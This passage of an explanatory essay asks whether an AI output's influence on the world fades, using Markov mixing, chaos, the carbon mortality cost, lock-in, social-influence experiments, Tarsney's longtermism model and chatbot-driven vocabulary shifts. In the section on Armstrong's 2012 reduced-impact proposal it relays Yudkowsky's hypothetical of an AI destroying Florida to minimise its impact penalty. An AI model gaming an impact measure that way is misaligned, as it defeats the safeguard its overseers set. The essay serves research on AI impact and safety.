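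When we apply this to two different starting probabilities and subtract the results, the 0.1 cancels, so the gap between them shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step. If the driver who stops for the woman with the antibiotic turns a clear street into a jammed one, the gap starts at 1 and falls to about 0.01 after 20 steps, or three hours and twenty minutes.

The gap never quite reaches zero, but its sum over all time is finite:

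1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

So the jam adds, on average, five ten-minute periods of jammed traffic to the street's entire future, including the first. If stopping for her raises the chance of a jam by one percentage point, the expected addition is half a minute. Knowing that this total is finite is far more useful for safety than knowing only that the gap fades. A gap that shrank like 1/t would be down to 1% after a hundred steps, but its sum would grow without limit.

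Realised influence on the street depends on how the two futures are paired, as it did for the coin tosses. Suppose a list sets the moments at which the street switches between clear and jammed. If both futures use the same list, the street is jammed in one whenever it is clear in the other, and realised influence stays at 1 for ever. The same 0.1 chance of switching also results if, at each step, the street is reset with probability 0.2 and a fair coin decides its new state, because a reset changes the state half the time. If both futures share the resets and the coins, they are identical from the first reset on, and realised influence is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. If the output disturbs later traffic so thoroughly that the two futures switch independently, realised influence settles at 1/2. Expected influence is the same in all three cases.

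The mathematician Roland Dobrushin gave a general form of this calculation in the 1950s. Let K(x, ·) be the probability distribution of the next state when the present state is x. Dobrushin's contraction coefficient is the largest total variation distance between the next-step distributions of any two states:

δ = max TV(K(x, ·), K(y, ·)), over all states x and y.

For any two distributions P and Q over the present state, with PK and QK the distributions one step later,

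TV(PK, QK) ≤ δ · TV(P, Q).

To see why, suppose the distance between P and Q is 0.3. The two distributions share 0.7 of their probability, and that part evolves identically. We can match the remaining 0.3 of P with the remaining 0.3 of Q, state by state, and the next-step distributions of each matched pair are at most δ apart. The new distance is therefore at most 0.3δ. *Mixing speed and stability of SRB measures through optimal transportation* (2023) uses a similar argument for maps that stretch a circle, where any two sufficiently smooth densities must share at least a fixed amount of probability.

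For the street, δ is 0.8. Whenever δ is below 1, the distance after n steps is at most δⁿ times the original distance, and the sum of the distances over all steps is at most the original distance divided by 1 − δ. This holds for every measurement with values between 0 and 1 and for every starting state, even one that somebody knows exactly.

In large systems, the coefficient δ is rarely far enough below 1 to be useful. If a thousand such streets switch independently, about 900 will be clear after ten minutes if all start clear, and about 100 if all start jammed. These two distributions hardly overlap, so δ differs from 1 by less than 10⁻²⁰⁰ and the one-step bound is useless. Treating many steps as one gives a better bound. After 35 steps, even the all-clear and all-jammed starts lead to distributions only about 1% apart, so a thousand streets take only about fifteen steps longer than a single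 street to get that close. This calculation assumes that the streets are independent. If jams spread from street to street, the city could take far longer to lose all trace of its starting state, and finding out how long would require studying how the streets affect each other.

### What the result depends on

An output's effect vanishes from the probabilities only if something else is uncertain. In the street example, the uncertainty comes from the rules, and in the doubling map it comes from incomplete knowledge of the starting point. If the world is deterministic, all uncertainty is of the second kind, so the effect need not vanish for an observer who knows the position of every molecule.

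The probability distribution over the starting state must also be reasonably smooth. Park traces this point to Henri Poincaré, who noticed that almost any such distribution leads to the same odds later on. A distribution with very fine structure may lead to different odds. In the doubling map, an output that set the eleventh binary digit of x to zero would guarantee that x was below one half after ten steps. Nobody would do that by accident, but an agent that could read and choose the digit might do it on purpose.

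Whether an effect disappears also depends on how finely we measure. In the doubling map, the total variation distance fell because two different numbers can lead to the same result. In classical mechanics, however, every exact state of a closed collection of molecules has exactly one past and one future, so its motion is reversible. Each event at the start therefore corresponds to one later event with the same probability. This means the event with the largest gap in probability has a counterpart with the same gap at every later time, so the total variation distance never shrinks.

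Park mentions a system called the baker's map, which shows how a gap can persist and still be invisible to nearly everyone. It has two coordinates between 0 and 1:

(x, y) → (2x, y/2) if x is below 1/2

(x, y) → (2x − 1, (y + 1)/2) otherwise.

The x coordinate follows the doubling map. Whenever x loses its first binary digit, that digit becomes the first digit of y and shifts y's other digits one place to the right, so no information is lost. Suppose x starts with the same two blurred intervals as before, and y is equally likely to be anywhere. After twenty steps, the probabilities for the first ten digits of both coordinates are identical with and without the output, but reading the eleventh digit of y reveals the whole original gap of 0.31. After a thousand steps, finding that gap would require reading digit 991 of y.

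The usual picture of mixing is a drop of ink in a glass of water. The ink keeps the same volume as it spreads, but it stretches into ever thinner threads until any spoonful contains the same share of ink. Similarly, only averages over fairly large regions of possible states converge. Mixing might therefore help satisfy a safety specification that limits changes in the chance of rain in Leeds, but it would not help satisfy one that limits the total variation distance over the position of every molecule, however long the verifier waits.

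Even for coarse measurements, the time an effect takes to disappear from the probabilities varies. Lorenz noted that weekly average temperature and total weekly rainfall may stay predictable after the detailed pattern no longer is, so an effect on them could remain in the probabilities for longer. The time also depends on the starting state. Palmer shows that small rings of uncertainty in the 1963 Lorenz system keep their size for a while from one starting place, but spread over both halves of the system from another.

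Finally, the rules have to be the same in both futures, though they can change over time. Park cites work on climate models in which the seasons and the composition of the air change, but different sets of starting states still converge to a shared distribution that moves with the changing conditions. If the output changes the rules in one future, the two futures converge to different distributions. Suppose the output raises the chance that the clear street becomes jammed from 0.1 to 0.11, perhaps by persuading the council to retime a traffic light. The street will then be jammed 52.4% of the time in the long run instead of 50%, and further mixing won't remove the difference. In other systems, the rules stay fixed but the starting state continues to affect the probabilities indefinitely.

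### The equilibrium argument of 2012

Much the same disagreement came up early in AI safety, in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's post on the forum LessWrong, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012). Armstrong wanted to penalise an AI for changing the world. In his proposal, the AI writes the program of a second AI, and a random event with a small probability erases the program before it can run. The penalty compares the probabilities of various outcomes if the program survives with their probabilities if it is erased.

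Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that physics is too unstable for such a comparison. Even if the AI ran inside a sealed box that was later sterilised, any microscopic disturbance would spread and have larger and larger effects. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs about what will happen. Moving some electrons may have large effects, but it will hardly change the probability that the AI assigns to any outcome. Given enough random inputs, a chaotic system produces an equilibrium distribution, and changing a few of those inputs does not disturb it. He gave the example of a coin toss tomorrow, whose odds do not depend on what he does today.

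Yudkowsky answered with a story in which an AI's "YES" makes someone sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI works this out and, to keep its impact low, destroys Florida itself. Christiano suggested thinking of a hurricane as the outcome of a million separate yes-or-no events, where the hurricane happens if an odd number of them come out yes. Changing any one event then always changes whether there is a hurricane. But if the other events are independent, and each has a probability pᵢ of coming out yes, changing one event shifts the hurricane's probability by only

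|1 − 2p₁| × |1 − 2p₂| × |1 − 2p₃| × …

If the AI could predict each of the other events with 99.9% confidence, every factor would be 0.998. The shift would still be about 0.82 with a hundred events, but only about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹ with a million.

A commenter called wedrifid objected that the "background probability" of a hurricane only reflects somebody's ignorance, since physics determines whether the sneeze leads to one. That is true in a deterministic world, but it does not undermine Armstrong's penalty, which he defined by the AI's own beliefs. His post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, had already addressed the point by specifying that the AI should estimate the two probabilities first and then take the difference, which gives its expected influence. If it estimated the difference between the two worlds directly, it would be measuring realised influence, and would find a large difference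 whenever it suspected that a hurricane would strike somewhere else, even with no idea where. The choice matters in practice because, as Arbital's *Low impact* points out, an AI whose every action moves all the atoms in the atmosphere anyway might as well move them wherever it wants.

Yudkowsky was probably right that the disturbances spread, and Christiano was right that spreading alone does not change the odds. Christiano's calculation is sound, but it assumes that the AI is at least slightly and independently uncertain about a vast number of things that matter to the outcome. That assumption is safe for hurricanes, but the calculation does not cover effects that arise through less chaotic processes.

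Wedrifid then described a case in which researchers ask the AI whether a certain program ever halts, and it answers "YES". The program is built so that the answer settles a mathematical theorem. The theorem supplies a missing step in applied physics, which leads to a new way of producing energy. A capable AI could foresee much of this, because each step makes the next more likely, without a million coin tosses in between. Yudkowsky thought one such predictable case was enough to show that not every side effect would disappear from the probabilities. Christiano replied that he had only meant to deal with effects such as moving electrons. In his version, the penalty covers the world outside the box for one hour, and people read the answer after that hour. He accepted that the answer could then have a large effect, which the penalty would not reduce.

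## When an effect stays in the probabilities

Yudkowsky's sneeze and wedrifid's theorem would both change the future, but only the theorem would make some later outcomes predictably more likely. It would give people a new source of energy, which would keep affecting the world in the same direction for years. An effect can also stay in the probabilities because the world settles into a state it rarely leaves, or because people copy one another.

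### A wing flap and a tonne of carbon dioxide

A butterfly's wing flap lasts an instant, and even if it eventually changes the weather everywhere, it probably doesn't change the usual statistics of storms and heatwaves. A tonne of carbon dioxide also stirs the air, but it traps heat for as long as it stays there, and much of it stays for centuries. This changes how one day's weather develops into the next. Climate scientists estimate that a trillion tonnes warm the planet's surface by about 0.45°C, so one tonne warms it by about half a trillionth of a degree.

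One might expect such a small change to get lost among the storms. In many systems it doesn't, because they have a property called linear response: a small, lasting change in the rules shifts long-run averages in proportion to its size. If ε is the size of the change and f is what we measure, the new long-run average is

E_ε f ≈ E₀ f + Rε,

where R depends on the system and the measurement but not on ε. Unless R happens to be zero, a change a thousand times smaller has a thousandth of the effect, and never none at all.

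The street that switches between clear and jammed shows where the proportionality comes from. Suppose the retimed traffic light raises the chance that a clear street jams from 0.1 to 0.1 + ε. Since the street is clear about half the time, the new rule adds about ε/2 to the probability of a jam at every step. Each addition fades to 0.8 of its size per step, but a fresh one arrives every ten minutes. In the long run they add up to

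ε/2 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = ε/2 × 5 = 2.5ε.

For ε = 0.01, this gives a street jammed 52.5% of the time, compared with an exact figure of 52.4%. A changed rule therefore works like a small push repeated forever, and the more slowly the effect of each push fades, the further the rule can move the system.

The mathematical physicist David Ruelle proved in the 1990s that a class of idealised chaotic systems responds in this proportional way. Other chaotic systems, such as the logistic map x → ax(1 − x), don't. In that map, an arbitrarily small change in a can turn chaos into a repeating cycle, so the long-run average jumps about as a varies. Random disturbances tend to smooth out such jumps, and the climate has plenty of them. But nobody has proved that the real climate responds linearly, so anyone estimating the effect of a single tonne has to assume that it does.

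Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, made such an estimate for deaths by adding deaths from heat and cold to DICE-2016, a model that economists use to weigh the damage from climate change against the cost of cutting emissions. If emissions stay on a high path, each extra tonne emitted in 2020 causes 0.000226 deaths by the end of the century, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes (SciTechDaily). That equals the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans or 146 Nigerians, according to Columbia University's State of the Planet (2021).

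Bressler's figure is a difference between two averages, so it measures expected influence. A tonne's actual influence on deaths is probably far larger. If tiny disturbances rearrange the weather, the extra tonne changes where heatwaves strike for the rest of the century, and therefore who dies. On average, the deaths it causes and the deaths it prevents nearly cancel, leaving a net increase of 0.000226 deaths.

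The number is very uncertain. The low end of Bressler's range is negative, which would mean that extra warmth saves more people from cold than it kills through heat. He also left out deaths from infectious diseases and wars, and admits that the estimate could be "a vast underestimate", according to SciTechDaily. Because deaths rise faster than temperature, a tonne would do less harm if overall emissions were lower. In *Estimates of Country Level Temperature-Related Mortality Damage* (October 2021), Bressler, Moore and colleagues estimated the relation between temperature and deaths country by country, which gives later models finer data.

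An AI answer's waste heat stirs the air, as a butterfly's flap does, and the power station that supplies the data centre emits carbon dioxide. If an answer takes 0.3 watt-hours and each kilowatt-hour releases 400 grams of carbon dioxide, the answer adds about a tenth of a gram. Using Bressler's central estimate of deaths per tonne, that comes to roughly three expected deaths per hundred billion answers. A developer who left the climate out of the world model could therefore still roughly estimate this part of the answer's expected influence.

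### Whether one person's emissions do any harm

Some philosophers deny that amounts this small do any harm. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2005 that he has no duty to give up a Sunday drive in a car that burns a lot of petrol, because climate change will happen whether or not he goes and nobody could trace a flood or a heatwave to his drive. In 2018, he and Ewan Kingston also rejected the argument that such a drive is wrong because its expected value is negative.

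John Broome estimated in 2012 that a typical lifetime's emissions in a rich country take about six months of healthy life from other people. Bressler's central figure of 0.29 deaths per American implies a greater loss, unless the victims would have died within two years anyway. Replying to the deniers in 2019, Broome accepted that the atmosphere is unstable, so even a short drive will eventually change the weather all over the world and may cause some deaths and prevent others. He argued that the drive still does expected harm, because the extra carbon makes the average outcome slightly worse.

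Thresholds complicate the dispute. A heatwave may kill people only once the temperature passes a certain threshold, and half a trillionth of a degree will almost never push it over. The usual reply is to multiply the small chance of crossing the threshold by the size of the harm. Mark Budolfson objects that this chance can be much smaller than the average suggests if there is slack in the system. For instance, a shop may throw away so much unsold meat that one customer's purchase doesn't change how much it orders.

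Slack of this kind is harder to find in the weather. Suppose the temperature of the hottest day next summer is uncertain by several degrees, with a probability density of 10% per degree near the dangerous level. Warming every possible summer by Δ degrees then raises the chance of passing that level by 0.1Δ, however small Δ is. For one tonne the increase is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, but it applies to a great many places, days and people. So Broome seems right about expected harm, though it doesn't follow that such a small expected harm makes the drive wrong.

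Laws can absorb a small change even where physical processes would not. Where a government caps total emissions and companies trade permits, a power station that emits an extra tonne needs an extra permit, which leaves another company with one fewer. Total emissions then stay the same unless the government changes the cap. Anyone estimating an output's expected influence has to check for arrangements like this, because they can reduce that influence to zero even when every earlier step is predictable.

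### States that the world rarely leaves

Even if the rules stay fixed, an effect can last when the world has more than one state to settle into. Simple climate models from 1969 have at least two stable states. With the same sunlight, the Earth could be mostly free of ice or completely frozen, because ice reflects the sunlight that would otherwise melt it. People also create stable states by convention, such as driving on the left or on the right. Either choice lasts because nobody gains by switching alone.

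Take a world that switches between two such states with a probability of one in a million a year in each direction. This is the street again with much smaller numbers. The gap between the two starting states begins at 1 and shrinks each year by a factor of

1 − 0.000001 − 0.000001 = 0.999998.

After a thousand years the effect is still at 99.8% of its original size, and after 500,000 years it is at 37%. Summed over all time, it comes to 1/0.000002, or 500,000 years. An output that raises the initial probability of one state by one in a million therefore adds half a year, on average, to the time the world will spend in that state. In the street example, even an output that turned a clear road into a certain jam added only fifty minutes. Both systems are mixing, so the effect eventually disappears from the probabilities in each, but for the world this takes longer than our species has existed.

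Some states, such as the extinction of a species, are irreversible. An output that leads to one has a permanent effect only if the alternative would also have lasted. If a rare plant already has a 1% chance of dying out each year, an output that kills it now shortens its expected survival by about a hundred years. Within 500 years, the plant would almost certainly have died out anyway. In general, if the yearly probabilities of switching between two states are a and b, an output that changes the current state changes the expected total time spent in each by 1/(a + b) years, which is infinite only if both probabilities are zero.

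The philosopher Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, calls the durability of the alternative "complement persistence". The longtermism he examines is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. He also notes that a difference can last without mattering. Someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years. A total variation distance that covered the object's position would stay near its maximum throughout.

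Lock-in preserves a shift in the odds, but something else has to produce the shift. Suppose a parliament is about to decide by a single vote which side of the road the country will drive on. The woman with the antibiotic delays a few members, without tending to delay one side more than the other. The delay could decide the outcome for centuries, so its realised influence would be large and lasting, but its expected influence would be zero from the start. If an assistant instead gives a wavering member a good argument for driving on the right, and this raises the chance of that outcome by two percentage points, most of that increase will last as long as the choice does.

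Tarsney suggests that some institutions and values may become locked in like this, but that we may understand societies too poorly to tell which ones while they can still change. He presents this as a problem for people trying to improve the far future, but it is also a problem for a verifier, who can't rule out a lasting effect without knowing which parts of society are about to become locked in.

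### What one random upvote does

Social life can preserve an early difference without any fixed states, because people often choose what others have already chosen. The simplest model is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this for ever. If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the red share is 2/3. The next draw takes that share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and to 1/2 with probability 1/3, and the weighted average of these is again 2/3. The same holds at every later step, so the expected red share stays at 2/3. If the first draw is blue, it stays at 1/3.

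Nothing in the urn pulls the share back, and early draws matter much more than later ones. The first draw raises the drawn colour's expected share by a third, while a draw from an urn with fifty balls of each colour raises it by about 1%. Real crowds differ from the urn because people also judge what they choose, which may correct an early accident.

In a 2013 experiment, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen new comments on a news site similar to Reddit one fake upvote or one fake downvote, and left the rest alone. They randomised the votes because a comment with many upvotes might simply be a good one. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. A fake upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, according to The Living Library's *Social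 Influence Bias*. Readers tended to correct the fake downvotes. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) describes the result as path dependence, which means that the final rating depends on the order in which votes arrive.

The upvote differs from a wing flap because its effect has a predictable direction. Another experiment comes closer to running the same world several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 participants could download any of 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

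All eight worlds started with every count at zero but ended up with different hits. Seeing the counts made success more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could end up almost anywhere. A song that ranked 26th among listeners who saw no counts came first in one world and 40th in another.

The spread between worlds shows that early accidents can have a large realised influence on which songs succeed, but it doesn't give the expected influence of any particular download. To measure that, researchers have to change the counts themselves. Salganik and Watts (2008) did this in *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverting the popularity ranking in an experiment with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the market as a whole did not settle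 into the inverted order.

Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, tested the same question on websites people already used. They gave money to 100 of 200 unfunded projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and rated a random subset of 305 new product reviews on Epinions as "very helpful". They also gave awards to some of Wikipedia's most productive editors and added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 petitions on Change.org. Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, reports that the recipients later did better on all four sites, though the effect on petitions was weak. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues later repeated the petition experiment with 400 more closely matched petitions, and found that the more signatures they added, the more often people signed.

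The table gives the length of each study and the size of the effect. The Kickstarter period comes from *Nothing succeeds like success* (2014), and the Wikipedia figures come from an earlier experiment with awards, *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*.

| Random nudge | Later difference | Length of study |
|---|---|---|
| One upvote on a comment | Final rating 25% higher | 5 months |
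| A donation to a Kickstarter project | 70% attracted further donors, against 39% | 24 days |
| A "very helpful" rating on Epinions | 14.9 further positive ratings, against 11.4 | 14 days |
| An award to a Wikipedia editor | Median productivity 60% higher than without the award | 90 days |

Gifts from more donors did not help much more than a gift from one. In a further Kickstarter test, 32% of projects with no gift attracted a donor, compared with 74% after a gift from one donor and 87% after gifts from four. The difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant. Van de Rijt and colleagues concluded that feedback alone may not be able to produce the extreme inequality that people often blame on it.

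None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether the effects are permanent. The productivity gap on Wikipedia stayed roughly constant for the whole 90 days. But if a decline of less than a tenth would have gone unnoticed, an effect that faded exponentially with an average life of two and a half years would have looked the same as a permanent one.

Some studies cover longer periods but have less control over who gets the early success. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025) cites work by Bol and colleagues on researchers who had only just won or only just missed a European grant. In the following years, the narrow winners brought in funding at about twice the rate of the narrow losers. A short-lived nudge may also have lasting effects. Few people look at a tweet after a week, but if it helps someone get a first academic job, that job can shape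 their career. For *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* (2026), economists promoted randomly chosen candidates' papers on Twitter during one hiring season and found that those candidates did better in the job market.

An AI's public rating or recommendation is a nudge much like an upvote, but the private answer about the antibiotic is not, at least until the woman repeats it to her brother. If an assistant leans the same way in many answers, its influence is more like that of a changed rule than a single vote.

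### Events that cancel an effect

Tarsney's model puts these considerations about durability into one formula. Someone tries to move the world into a better state S, such as the survival of civilisation. Later events can stop the state of the world from depending on what that person did. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation anyway, or a new civilisation might arise where the old one had died out. Either event plays the same role as a reset of the street.

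If these events arrive at random at a constant rate r, the probability that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt). In the simpler of Tarsney's two models, humanity never leaves the Solar System, and the expected value of the effort is

EV = p·v ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = p·v·(1 − e^(−rT))/r.

Here p is how much the effort changes the probability of being in state S when the far future begins, a thousand years from now. The value of a year in that state is v, and T is when the Earth may become uninhabitable, 500 million years later.

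Tarsney applies the model to a philanthropist with a million dollars to spend on preventing human extinction. He assumes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. For v he takes six billion years of healthy life per year, roughly what the world produces now. If cancelling events arrive once in a million years on average, then

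EV = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ = 120 years of healthy life.

The same money spent on public health in poor countries would yield about 10,000. Preventing extinction does better in this model only if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 80 million years.

In Tarsney's other model, humanity spreads to other stars after the first thousand years, so the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time. If cancelling events happen once per million years, the million dollars yields about 470 billion years of healthy life. The far-future option does better than the health spending if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. Even for someone who gave settlement of the stars a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the rate of one cancelling event per million years another one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected value would be 47 times that of the health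 spending.

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds if one maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends almost entirely on those tiny probabilities, which he considers a reason for unease. He also thinks reforms of institutions or values may be easier to undo than extinction, or easier for someone else to achieve later, which would give them a higher r.

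Uncertainty about r matters more than one might expect. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an effect lasts a hundred years on average and a 1% chance that it lasts a million. The overall average is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 years,

and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case. A longtermist who wants to show that an effort is worthwhile therefore has to worry that r might be high. Someone who wants to show that an output is safe has the opposite problem. With p as the shift in the odds, the total expected influence is at most p/r, so a useful upper bound needs evidence that r is not too low, and no experiment that lasts a few months can supply it.

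### Does the future hinge on small changes?

The AI researcher Joshua Achiam thinks a disagreement of this kind lies behind many arguments about advanced AI. His *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety* contrasts two pictures of the long-term future. In the first, which he compares to chaos theory, everything depends on small changes that people make during a short period around now. In the second, which he compares to statistical mechanics, many AI systems develop gradually, large-scale trends determine the path, and individual efforts are only noise around it. He describes his own position as about 10% the first view and 90% the second, but he still thinks careless decisions about AI could do a lot of harm or permanently close off good futures.

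Chaos doesn't quite fit Achiam's first view, because in a chaotic system that mixes, small changes alter nearly every detail but leave the long-run odds alone. Nobody can use such changes to make things go better without extremely precise knowledge. People who want to save the future need something more like the vote on which side of the road to drive on, where an early push has a predictable direction and the result is hard to reverse. Both views can also be true, but of different quantities. Weather patterns depend on tiny disturbances, while the planet's average temperature depends mostly on sunlight and the composition of the air.

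Achiam says researchers need to get better at finding out which view describes reality, but does not propose a test. One test, modelled on the parallel music worlds, would be to start many copies of a small society from the same conditions and see whether they end up alike. Researchers could also follow the effects of randomly assigned advantages for decades instead of weeks. Neither method would settle what happens to a whole civilisation, because there is only one to observe.

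Luck often decides whether an assassination attempt succeeds, so attempts on national leaders can serve as accidental experiments. In 2009 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Countries that lost an autocrat in this way were more likely to move towards democracy, and the change tended to last. This supports the first view, at least over the years that Jones and Olken examined. Inventions often support the second. On the same day in 1876, Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray filed notice of a very similar device, so the world would have had telephones soon enough without Bell. But control of the industry depended on who won the patent. Bell did, and the company that grew out of it dominated American telephony until 1984.

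## Many outputs from the same system

A single private answer to a medical question has very little influence on the world, even if its effects last. But a popular assistant gives billions of answers, all from the same model. The size of their combined effect depends mostly on whether the individual effects go in the same direction.

### How small effects add up

Suppose each answer from a medical assistant either sends someone to a doctor they would not have seen, or leads someone to skip a visit they would have made. If both are equally likely and the answers are independent, most of the changes cancel. To find out how much is left, take N effects with an average of zero and a typical size of s. Squaring their sum gives N squares, each s² on average, plus a product for every pair of effects. The products average to zero because the effects are independent. The typical size of the total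 is therefore

√(Ns²) = s√N.

A million answers would change the number of visits by about 1,000, in a direction nobody could predict.

Now suppose that extra visits are very slightly more common than skipped ones, at 50.05% against 49.95%. Each answer then adds an average of b = 0.001 visits, and N answers add Nb. This shared bias overtakes the noise when Nb = s√N, which gives

N = (s/b)².

Here b is a thousandth of s, so the bias equals the noise after a million answers, when both are about 1,000 visits. After a hundred million answers, the noise has grown to 10,000 visits and the bias to 100,000.

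In July 2025, ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day, and it has gained users since. With one answer per message, the noise in a day's total effect is 50,000s, where s is the standard deviation of a single answer's effect. A bias of a thousandth of s per answer would add up to fifty times that. Over a year at the same rate, a bias of only a millionth of s per answer would match the noise.

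The noise is realised influence, and the bias is expected influence. The expected influence of one answer may be a thousand times smaller than its realised influence, and so seem safe to ignore, but over a year of answers from the same model, expected influence may be nearly all that matters.

The same noise makes a bias hard to detect in testing. A developer who measures the effects of n answers can estimate the average effect to within about s/√n, so she needs more than (s/b)² answers to detect a bias of b. If she tests a hundred thousand answers, she will probably miss a bias that outweighs the noise only after a million. The bias can exist without anyone intending it or knowing its direction. A quirk of training could have gone either way, but once the model is released, it pushes every answer the same way.

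The formula assumes that b stays the same. But developers replace their models and people react to what they read, so the total may grow more slowly than Nb or even reverse. Researchers have to measure how far real outputs share a direction, and for how long.

### Words that models prefer

Word choice is a convenient way to look for a shared direction, because words are easy to count and there are records from before chatbots existed. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each of the 34 languages and compared its endings with the originals. In English, the verb "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with that meaning were among the model's 200 most overused words in 24 of the languages.

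The preference has reached published writing. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published since 2010. They projected each word's 2024 frequency from its 2021 and 2022 frequencies, then compared the projection with the actual frequency. "Delves" was 28 times as common as projected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected. This difference is an estimate of expected influence, with the projected trend as the baseline.

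Kobak and colleagues also grouped such words together. The share of abstracts containing at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 percentage points above the projection, and the gap for a separate set of ten common words was 13.4 points. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the year's abstracts, and about 40% in some groups of papers. These are minimum estimates, because an edited abstract may contain none of the listed words. If the projection is right, each gap is also a lower bound on the total variation distance between the actual distribution of abstracts and the one expected without language models, because that distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event.

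Vocabulary changes for other reasons too. The pandemic made up to 190 words unusually frequent in a year, but nearly all were subject-matter words such as "respiratory". In 2024, 454 words were unusually frequent, and most were stylistic verbs and adjectives. Kobak and colleagues can't tell whether an author pasted in a model's wording or picked up the word from reading, though they think the latter has a much smaller effect.

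Later figures are higher. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that the share of full-text articles from the publisher MDPI containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that the share of civil and environmental engineering abstracts showing the influence of language models grew from 15.3% in 2024 to 26.9% in 2025.

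The best-known words have since declined. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that "delve" peaked in 2024 and had fallen by 2026 in papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Authors may have learned to avoid it, or newer models may produce it less often. The shift toward a wider vocabulary and denser word choice did not reverse, so correcting the words people noticed may have left less visible changes in place.

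News changed less than scientific writing. Juzek measured how often the 20 words that the model overused most in each language appeared in news from 2020–2021 and from 2023–2024. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while the frequency of words that the model used about as often as people did fell by 4.5%. But the overused words became less common in eight of the languages, and journalists may have written some of the later articles with AI.

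### From the page into speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence than published writing that people have adopted a chatbot's words, because a writer can publish a word the chatbot chose without adopting it. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words of conversation from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, five of them significantly, while "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. The synonyms they used for comparison showed no overall change. With so few words, it's hard to rule out that some were already becoming fashionable and that the models just picked up the trend.

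Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues addressed this in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) with a much larger collection, which grew to 824,634 podcast episodes in a later revision. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they found a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release, and used that mix to predict how often the word would have been used without ChatGPT. The table shows how far the use of "delve" departed from the prediction.

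| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | Last six months, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| All subjects | +9% | −35% |

In sports podcasts, "delve" fell slightly in the first period. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for 28 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had come out then, they found no comparable rise in the words it favours most, which is evidence against a trend that had already begun. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their predicted levels, but the shared push towards "delve" reversed in less than two years, and the word dropped below its predicted level after people began to associate it with AI and OpenAI's newer models stopped favouring it.

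Yakura and colleagues also tested the effect directly by having 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 of the 496 had noticed a pattern in its vocabulary. Because the words were assigned at random, the difference can be attributed to the chatbot, but the experiment didn't measure how long the effect lasts.

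### Fewer different ideas

If a model nudged many people towards the same suggestions, their ideas would become less varied. That could matter more than the overuse of words such as "delve", which does little harm. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. A 2025 meta-analysis of 28 studies by Niklas Holzner, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel also found that help from AI improved people's creative performance, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but reduced the diversity of their ideas, by 0.86 standard deviations.

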